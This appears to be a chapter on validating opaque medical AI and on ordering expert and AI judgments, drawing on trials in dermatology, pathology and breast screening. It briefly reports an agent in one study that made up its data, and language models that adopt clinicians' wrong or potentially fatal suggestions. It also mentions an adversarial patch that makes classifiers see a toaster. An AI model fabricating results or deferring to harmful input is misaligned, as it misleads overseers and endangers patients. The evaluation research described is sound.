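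Handing a task over to an AI requires good evidence that it is reliable in the setting where people will use it. Written test cases like those in Goh and colleagues' trial are not enough. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for routine deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close. It also helps if the AI rarely lacks relevant evidence and someone can discover its errors in time to correct them.

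Handing decisions over to the AI should be done openly, as it is when DERM discharges NHS patients without a dermatologist. If a dermatologist instead signs every result after only glancing at it, patients will believe that she judged their case, and she will take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. An open handover lets patients know what they are relying on, and she can spend the time this saves on patients whose lesions the AI cannot classify reliably.

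## Validating an AI whose reasoning cannot be inspected

A hospital that uses an AI to sort skin lesions needs evidence that it sorts them well, and so does a dermatologist deciding how far to defer to it. Since they cannot follow an image classifier's reasoning, they can get this evidence through *validation*, which means testing an AI's outputs against known answers, in the setting where people will use it, to establish how reliable it is.

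### Reliability without a known mechanism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) explains why such testing can justify belief in a result. The paper is about computer simulations, which run through more steps than a person could check, so scientists could believe hardly any results if they had to survey every step first. It starts instead from Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not, and the drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

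Their own theory, *computational reliabilism*, applies this to computers and adds a condition. Goldman requires only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also require scientists to have reasons for trusting the methods they used to establish its reliability, which creates what they call a "retrospective reliability chain". For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, even if the rest of the program is perfect. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

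They list four sources of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation, where verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly and validation compares its results with the world. Robustness analysis checks whether several differently built models agree, so that a result is not a quirk of one model. Another source is a history of successes and failures. The last is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

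*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the case to medical AI. The four sources do not all apply equally well there. A simulation implements equations that someone wrote down, but there is no written theory of skin cancer to verify a trained classifier against. The case for trusting the classifier therefore has to rest mostly on validation.

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even if the AI is reliable. This is a serious problem for a doctor who claims to know that a particular patient is safe, but it matters less to a hospital choosing an AI for thousands of patients, because the hospital mainly needs to know how often the AI will be wrong.

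### Koskinen's missing person

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliability alone does not justify depending on work one cannot check. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues in this way. On the view she defends, this is acceptable only because they can trust those colleagues, who are responsible for what they do and could betray that trust. The view also covers instruments, because a biologist who does not understand her microscope trusts its designers, who do.

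Nobody, not even its developers, fully understands an opaque AI. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for how it works or for the value judgments built into it, such as which kind of error to risk. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well, but says they explain when to rely on a system and ignore the question of whom to trust.

One of her examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a photograph a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why this works, and no developer could have ruled out this weakness in a classifier before someone tried it.

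Several philosophers have replied. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and that some uncertainty is inevitable in any empirical science, including science done entirely by humans. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Scientists can rely on it because trustworthy researchers have tested its predictions, even though nobody can follow how it makes them. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the stronger claim that a good enough record can make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable AI, not merely rely on it.

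The AlphaFold2 reply seems right about reliance, but Koskinen's argument still has the practical lesson that someone must be accountable for an AI's tests if nobody can vouch for how it works. A named person at the hospital can defend the choice of test cases, the source of the correct answers and the number of missed melanomas the hospital was willing to accept. That person cannot rule out a weakness that nobody thought to test for, so part of the gap Koskinen describes remains.

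### Testing an instrument or vetting an expert

People also disagree about what kind of thing they are testing. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that we could accept some opaque AI the way laypeople accept experts' verdicts, if we can establish its trustworthiness by other means. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the comparison, arguing that experts and AI systems are not entitled to the same blind trust just because both may be opaque to a layperson. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think an AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

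How a hospital should test an AI depends on whether the AI is more like an instrument or a doctor. A technician calibrates a thermometer against known temperatures across its whole range, and again after a repair. An employer vets a doctor by checking her degree and references and perhaps interviewing her, which covers a tiny part of what she will do. Vetting works because people who have one ability usually have related ones. Someone who has passed her medical exams will almost certainly notice that her patient is a child.

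*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) found that language models could give advice with the potential for severe harm, even though such models do well on tests of medical knowledge. An exam pass is therefore weaker evidence about an AI than about a doctor, so a hospital should test an AI on each task it will perform, as it would test an instrument.

But Majszak and Sartori have a point about language models in particular. A language model accepts any question in medicine, so nobody can calibrate it on all of them as they would calibrate a thermometer on its one scale. For open-ended work, evaluators have to use methods for vetting experts, such as asking specialists to appraise the model's advice without telling them who wrote it.

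### A validation procedure

Suppose the hospital wants an AI to identify patients who can go home without seeing a dermatologist.

The hospital should first define the task precisely enough to test, such as "deciding from one dermatoscopic photograph whether a pigmented lesion on an adult is harmless" rather than "assessing skin lesions". It should list the cases it excludes, such as children, nails and previously treated skin. It should also decide how many missed melanomas and unnecessary appointments it will accept before it sees any results, since people easily excuse a disappointing figure afterwards.

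*Step 2: collect local cases with trustworthy answers.* The cases should come from consecutive patients, and the developer should not have used them in training. The hospital's own staff should take the photographs with the hospital's cameras. Biopsies give the most reliable answers, but a test that uses only biopsied lesions, as Lynch's did, leaves out those that looked plainly harmless. The hospital can include these by re-examining those patients some months later.

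The third step is to test the exact version of the AI that the hospital intends to use, with the same information that staff will give it. The hospital should not show the results to the clinicians treating the patients, and it should count missed melanomas and false alarms separately.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose the AI makes no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

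p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an AI makes no errors in 300 test cases, a hospital can be 95% confident only that the AI's error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the AI would make about 200 mistakes in 20,000 cases. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases approximates this upper limit, so it takes about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The result is even weaker evidence about the most dangerous errors. If only 12 of the 300 lesions were melanomas and the AI caught them all, the same calculation with 12 in place of 300 shows that it could miss as many as 22% of melanomas. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make a similar point about serious harms that occur in about 1% of cases. A hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten such events, and they consider ten enough to detect a problem but not to measure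 it precisely.

The fourth step is to break the results down by subgroup. Suppose the AI is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of the 1,000 have a type of lesion that was rare in its training data. It could be right about only 35 of those 50, or 70%, and still reach 95% overall by being right about 915 of the other 950. The 5% of patients with that type of lesion would then account for 30% of the errors.

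The hospital could easily miss this in a small test. A test of 300 cases would include only about 15 from the subgroup, and if the AI got ten of those right, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from about 42% to 85%. The hospital can address this by collecting extra cases from the subgroups that matter, such as patients with darker skin, and then weighting them back to their real share when it calculates the overall figure. It should choose these subgroups in advance, because if it searches through dozens afterwards, some will look bad by chance.

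*Step 5: set rules for out-of-scope cases.* A classifier that must choose one of six labels will choose one even for an insect bite or a blurred photograph. Staff therefore need a rule they can apply before they see its answer, such as sending every child straight to a dermatologist. The hospital should include some excluded cases in the test to see whether staff and software stop them. It should also count how many patients are out of scope, because if a third are, the AI will save much less work than planned.

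*Step 6 is to repeat the test after every model update.* Users usually cannot tell how an update has changed an AI's behaviour. A new version may correct 20 old errors and introduce 10 new ones, which raises its average accuracy but leaves staff looking for mistakes in the wrong places. Testers should run both versions on the same cases and read every case where the answers differ. They should also add fresh cases, because the developer may have tuned the new version on the old ones.

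This step depends on the supplier announcing its updates, so the hospital needs a contract that requires it to. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to secure the right to run silent tests and obtain the logs. They also want named people who can pause the AI and must order a new audit after any material version change. These people would fill some of the gap Koskinen describes.

### Where the known answers come from

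Even a seemingly objective test like a biopsy needs a pathologist to read the slide, and much professional work has no comparable test. Only other lawyers can judge whether a contract clause protects the client, and only other doctors can judge whether a treatment plan is sensible. The chain of reliable methods that Durán and Formanek require therefore depends on skilled people.

The people who decide the correct answers for a test have to work without seeing the AI's. If a panel of dermatologists sees the AI's label before agreeing on the correct diagnosis, the test partly compares the AI with itself. The AI can also copy the clinician. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis by Everett and colleagues (2026) of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered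 first. Testers should therefore also remove the clinician's opinion from the notes they give the AI.

Deskilling threatens validation as well as day-to-day work. If dermatologists could no longer diagnose lesions unaided, they would also be less able to tell whether next year's AI was better than this year's.

Even careful experts make mistakes, and an AI that makes the same mistakes will score higher when it is tested against their answers. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect AI would score 97%, while an AI that reproduced all the experts' mistakes would score 100%. This is a realistic concern for models that learned from text and labels produced by the same profession.

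### When clinicians and AI make the same mistakes

The hospital also needs to know how often the AI and its clinicians are wrong about the same patients, because a second opinion that shares the first one's errors adds little. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this before it adopts a language model. Clinicians record their own diagnosis first, the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information, and evaluators score both against an independent standard. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

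| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The 80 cases are errors the AI might prevent, and the 60 are errors it might introduce. If the hospital had only compared the AI's answers with its clinicians' answers on a yes-or-no question, it would have found 140 disagreements to investigate but missed the 15 shared errors, because the AI and the clinicians gave the same answer.

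The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.7%, of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many, so the AI can catch fewer of the clinicians' errors than its accuracy suggests.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. But they calculate that a pair whose errors were independent would pass this test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and only 60% of the time with 20,000. Few hospitals could use the rule as a pass mark, though the four counts would still be useful, particularly if someone looked closely at the shared errors.

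Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these counts for its own cases, so the evidence comes from other settings. They cite Zöller and colleagues (2025), who compared physicians and AI models on 2,133 written cases and found that physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. That result is more encouraging for pairing a doctor with an AI than for using one AI to check another. In breast screening, however, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that the cancers radiologists had trouble diagnosing were also difficult for AI.

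A 1986 software engineering experiment suggests why. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are hard, so everyone is more likely to get them wrong.

Wu and colleagues found signs that the errors of physicians and AI differ in useful ways. In their randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for patients, and some of the physicians had help from a language model. Those physicians left out many of the model's good suggestions. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own answers. The researchers calculated this afterwards, and nobody has shown that physicians can achieve it in practice. These studies suggest that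 human and AI errors overlap more than chance would predict but far from completely, and that the overlap varies enough between tasks that a hospital has to measure its own.

### Written advice and multi-step agents

A classifier's answer is one of a few labels, so testers can mark it right or wrong. A page of advice is harder to mark because it may contain six good recommendations and one dangerous one, or leave out the only thing that mattered. Two very different pages may also both be acceptable.

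Wu and colleagues' benchmark shows how much work it takes to grade such advice. They based 100 cases on real questions from doctors to specialists and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms, which took 12,747 ratings. Depending on the model, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook because nothing in the text looks wrong. The true error rates may be lower, because the grading often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it.

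The wording of a case also affects how well a model does. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra detail in the medical history, and every model did worse on the altered versions. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers should vary the wording and run each case several times. Five runs on each of 60 cases still cover only 60 patients, so they should not be counted as 300 cases.

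An agent that carries out a long task by itself is even harder to validate. If it takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only 82% of tasks without an error. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but an early mistake can also spoil everything that follows.

Old records are of limited use for testing agents. If an agent orders a blood test that the patient's doctor never ordered, the records contain no result to give it. Testers have to build a simulated workplace or let the agent work under close supervision, and either takes far longer than running a classifier on stored photographs. They have to examine the agent's steps as well as the outcome. The agent in Ma and colleagues' study had made up its data, and someone who checked only the final accuracy figure would have passed it.

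### What a benchmark score leaves out

A published benchmark score is a fair way to choose which AI systems to test. It cannot replace the test, even though validation is expensive, partly because the benchmark's mix of patients differs from the mix where the system will be used.

Suppose an AI correctly labels 90% of melanomas as dangerous and 90% of harmless lesions as harmless. On a benchmark where half the lesions are melanomas, 90% of its warnings are correct. Now suppose a clinic uses the same AI on 1,000 lesions, of which only 20 (2%) are melanomas. It flags 18 of the melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless lesions, so only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct. A dermatologist who expects the benchmark's 90% will greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged lesion is a melanoma.

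The product staff use may also perform differently from the benchmarked model. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into medical AI products by hand, each product scored lower than it had in automated testing, where they had both results. They ran the two kinds of test at somewhat different times, which may explain part of the gap. Prompting for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models but made the specialised clinical tools worse.

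A benchmark also does not show how an AI's errors relate to those of the people who will work with it. Amoei and colleagues point out that two models can both be 90% accurate when one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches what the clinicians miss. A hospital could not use these scores to choose between them, and would have to try both models on cases its own clinicians had already diagnosed.

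## Choosing who judges first, the expert or the AI

A hospital that has tested an AI on its own patients still has to decide when its dermatologists will see the AI's answers. A dermatologist can read the AI's label before she examines the lesion, or she can make her own diagnosis first and then read the AI's. Either order is called *AI-as-advisor* if she makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The hospital can also have her and the AI judge the lesion separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule.

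The order matters because people and language models both tend to be influenced by an answer they have already seen.

### A trial of AI first against AI second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these orders. The researchers reused the written cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues' trial, in which access to GPT-4 had barely helped physicians. This time they gave GPT-4 a long prompt telling it to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians could then discuss the case with it.

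The trial included 70 American physicians, 39 of whom were still in training. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote down their answers using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could keep or revise those answers. Their original answers also showed how well physicians did with conventional resources alone.

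Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI second and 85% when they used it first. The AI alone averaged 87% (median about 90%), but its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance. The 3-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range about 1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is only modest evidence for putting the AI first.

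When physicians consulted the AI after judging a case themselves, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in only 8%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, and the study can't rule this out because no group took a second look without AI. Writing down an opinion first took little extra time. The AI-second group spent 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the difference from 57 to 92 seconds.

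The trial cannot show how often physicians in the AI-first group dropped a correct idea after reading the AI's analysis, because they did not record an opinion before reading it.

### How strongly the AI's answer pulls an expert

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collected such unaided opinions from 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of cells in tissue images that were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know because a DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few of them. They judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

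Let *I* be an expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final estimate. The researchers measured the weight the expert gave to the AI as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert settled on 30%, the weight is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, with 0.48 when experts could take their time and 0.54 when they were hurried. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight.

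Averaging two equally good, independent estimates is sensible, so a weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily a mistake. It also probably overstates the AI's influence. The formula counts a change in either direction as the AI's influence, so an expert who moved from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% would receive a weight of 0.25 despite moving away from it. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how much estimates change anyway. A regression that accounted for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own a weight of 0.55. The 0.44 may still be too high, because an accurate second estimate would tend to resemble an accurate AI's estimate even if the expert never saw it. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is only suggestive, since hurried estimates may vary more.

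Experts judged whether samples contained at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. The clearest sign of harm is that, after seeing the AI's estimate, they switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times but corrected themselves only 29 times, out of 560 judgments. Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, but in those cases the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it.

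Even so, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An AI can therefore make a professional more accurate on average while causing mistakes that the professional would not have made alone.

Experts who see an AI's answer first sometimes overrule it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reading came from an AI or a radiologist, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. But their final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading than after a human one (80.8%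 against 85.0%), mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms and the radiologists did not remove them all.

The results were better in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies the review of judgments that courts issue against parties who fail to respond to a claim. The AI did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement they had to check. Assisted reviewers accepted some of its wrong recommendations (*overreliance*) but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Checking a list of requirements one at a time is probably easier than judging whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer.

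### When the AI follows the expert

If the expert answers first, the AI's answer can lose its independence. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 repeated physicians' diagnoses far more often when it had already seen them. Its proposed next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of the sampled cases when it had seen the physician's answers, against 24% when it had not. This happened even though its prompt included an instruction to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input. A physician who saw the AI arrive at the same diagnosis could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

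Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how AI models respond to correct and incorrect input from clinicians. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first analysed each case alone, then received it with notes from either a simulated expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the correct one or a simulated clinician whose list left it out.

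The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's notes than when working alone, and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading notes. The gain is hard to interpret because a model could copy the correct diagnosis from the expert's list without reasoning any better. The loss varied greatly, with OpenAI's GPT-4o dropping 29.8 points and one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Pro not dropping at all.

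The misleading notes also included harmful recommendations for next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs per case. Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of its runs. Across all models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal recommendations that remained in the output from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of an expert's helpful recommendations. Running a model 20 times costs more but takes no extra effort from the clinician.

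A model that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis when a simulated clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The GPT-5 configurations with extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but they accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. These models are now some generations old, so a hospital should test the one it uses in the same way.

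Lopez and colleagues recommend asking easily swayed models for their diagnosis before giving them the clinician's. They also found that telling the model the clinician was unsure helped. For GPT-5, a sentence saying so restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes without reducing the benefit of good ones.

The AI can answer first, as long as the expert doesn't read its answer until she has recorded her own. A dermatologist can write down her diagnosis while the AI analyses the case without seeing what she wrote. Neither then influences the other, so comparing their answers is informative. She should still give the AI every relevant fact, such as bleeding last week, but not her interpretation.

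### The hybrid confirmation tree

When an expert and an AI have judged separately and disagree, somebody has to settle the matter. In AI-as-advisor it is the same expert, who may cling to her first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving the decision to someone else. Their procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, is meant for questions with two possible answers:

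1. An expert judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the expert's answer.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second expert judges the case unaided, and that answer is final.

At least one human therefore always supports the final answer.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI-as-advisor on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. Its main drawback was that it needed a second expert to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

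The tree gained mostly by reducing *underreliance*, which means rejecting correct AI advice. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed with it, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In the tree, the second expert sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the person had initially been right. People who received the AI's advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second expert chose the correct answer only 47% of the time.

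The tree was about 10 points more accurate than people given advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In a group of patients for whom the AI is often wrong, the tree could easily do more harm than ordinary advice.

The researchers simulated the tree by combining judgments that people had already made. Only four of the ten datasets came from clinicians. In six of the ten, the people who received advice had already judged the same cases unaided, so the comparison is largely with an expert-first workflow, in which people have an earlier answer to defend. The tree also used more labour, and the researchers did not compare it with two people who both had AI advice. In a real clinic, the second expert would know that a case had reached her because of a disagreement, which might make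 her more careful or lead her to guess what the AI had said.

The second expert's skill makes a large difference. In the simulations, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but 1 point worse when a weak performer did. A hospital could therefore have junior dermatologists judge first and bring in its best diagnosticians only for disagreements.

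### The arithmetic of breaking ties

Let p_H be the accuracy of each expert and p_AI the accuracy of the AI, and assume for now that all their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer if the first expert and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second expert is right too. Its accuracy is therefore

p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)p_H + (1 − p_H)p_AI p_H

Suppose experts are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. The first expert and the AI are both right in 63.75% of cases. When they disagree, a second expert breaks the tie, correctly siding with the first expert in 8.44% of all cases and with the AI in 15.94%. The final answer is therefore right 88.1% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. The second expert has to break a tie in 32.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85). A majority vote of three such experts without AI would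 be right only 84.4% of the time and would take far more of their time.

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same formula gives the tree an accuracy of 91.9%, which is still much better than the experts alone but worse than the AI alone.

The reason is that the tree overrules the AI only when both experts disagree with it. The experts are both right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time, a ratio of 9 to 1. Overruling the AI therefore helps on average only if the AI's odds of being right are below 9 to 1, i.e. if its accuracy is below 90%. In general, the tree beats the AI alone if

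p_AI / (1 − p_AI) < (p_H / (1 − p_H))²

Better experts raise this limit. With experts who are right 85% of the time, the tree would beat any AI that is less than about 97% accurate. This is the earlier override condition applied to two people, and it is easier to meet because a second expert has to confirm each override.

It becomes much harder to meet if the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert is still right 75% of the time, but when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time instead of a quarter. With the 85% accurate AI, the tree's accuracy drops from 88.1% to 83.75%, below that of the AI alone. Two dermatologists with the same training could well make errors that overlap this much when they look at the same misleading photographs. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, likewise finds that when judgments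 are strongly correlated, there is no range of accuracies in which the tree beats both the AI alone and a human majority vote.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that independent human judgments may add little to a much stronger AI. They combined answers from people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, using a rule based on confidence to choose between them. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, the people on 49.9% by majority vote, and the combination on 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The participants were not experts, so professionals might have added more.

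### AI as one of two readers in breast screening

Breast screening in Britain already resembles the tree. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, the case goes to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if an AI replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two National Health Service centres, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed it. The study did not affect the women's care.

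The version with AI did as well as two human readers, within a margin set in advance. It caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. (The share of cancers caught looks low because the count includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have seen.) First and second readings by humans fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, total reading time would fall by about 40%.

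The saving depended heavily on each centre's rules for arbitration. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and its arbitrations rose by 142%. The other already arbitrated every proposed recall, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%.

Arbitration also removed much of the AI's potential benefit. The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's recalls of women who did have cancer or developed it later. Eighty of those cancers were found only through symptoms between screenings or at the next screening round, so following the AI might have led to earlier treatment. But some of these recalls were right by luck. In 36 of the 84 cases where researchers could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who found nothing there had good reason to overrule it.

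The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective clinical trial in which one radiologist and an AI together detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04), as did the AI alone (0.98). Arbitration between a human and an AI can therefore work at scale, but the human may add little to detection.

### Matching the order to the work

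Showing the AI's answer first makes most sense when the AI is clearly more accurate than the expert and its errors are easy to recognise, such as when a lawyer can compare each recommendation with a document. It is also reasonable when speed matters and mistakes are easy to reverse. However, Everett and colleagues' results suggest that showing the AI's answer first may save only about a minute on a case that takes more than ten. Time pressure may also increase the AI's influence, so a hurried professional who reads its answer first may be least able to reject a bad one.

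An expert should normally judge first if she has to explain the decision to a client and answer for it, or if she has evidence that the AI lacks. She should write down her answer, her main reasons and how sure she is before she opens the AI's analysis. The AI should not receive any of this until it has given its own answer. If they disagree, she can look for the fact or feature that explains the difference, then record her final decision beside the original one.

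The recorded first opinion is valuable even when she changes her mind, because without it nobody can tell whether she corrected the AI, the AI corrected her, or she abandoned a correct diagnosis. A hospital also needs counts from these records to judge her overrides and to find errors that she and the AI share. Forming the opinion gives her practice, and recording it lets the hospital check that she formed a view of the case, which is the first part of engagement. These benefits disappear if she fills in the form carelessly because she knows the AI's answer is coming.

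Separate judgments with a tie-breaker suit frequent yes-or-no decisions that justify the cost of a second expert, such as whether to recall a patient. The experts and the AI should be similarly accurate and tend to make different mistakes. The method works poorly for treatment plans or legal opinions, since two good ones will rarely match closely enough to count as agreement. It may also be too slow in an emergency. If the AI is much more accurate than both experts together, the method makes results worse.

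A hospital should change the tie-breaking rule if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the accuracies of 75% and 85% apply equally to melanomas and harmless lesions. If either the dermatologist or the AI can order a biopsy, together they will catch 96% of melanomas, compared with 88% under the tree. But they will also biopsy 36% of harmless lesions instead of 12%. The extra biopsies may be worth it for suspicious moles, but not for a screening programme in which most people are healthy.

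The tree also makes it harder to explain the diagnosis to the patient. In the example with the 85% accurate AI, the second expert sides with the AI against the first in almost 19% of cases. The first dermatologist can't honestly give her own reasons for a diagnosis she rejected, so the second should write down why she reached it and be available to explain it. Nobody checks the diagnosis when the first dermatologist and the AI agree, and in this example both are wrong in nearly 4% of cases. A hospital could find some of these errors by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second expert.

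## Checking the AI's answers: why experts miss errors and what helps

Whether she or the AI judges first, the dermatologist usually has to read the AI's answer at some point and decide whether it is right. A hospital might hope to prepare her for this by teaching her how language models work and go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians who had taken such a course.

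The 44 physicians had spent 20 hours learning what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional resources and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

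Physicians averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (plausible range 8 to 20). If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. The drop was probably larger for physicians who read the flawed advice, because only about 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

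In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from bad advice. The training may still have helped, since every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. A course can teach a physician that language models make mistakes, but she still has to work out which of the six answers contains one.

### Two measures of reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's answer. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question and cites the passages it used. The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer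 and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

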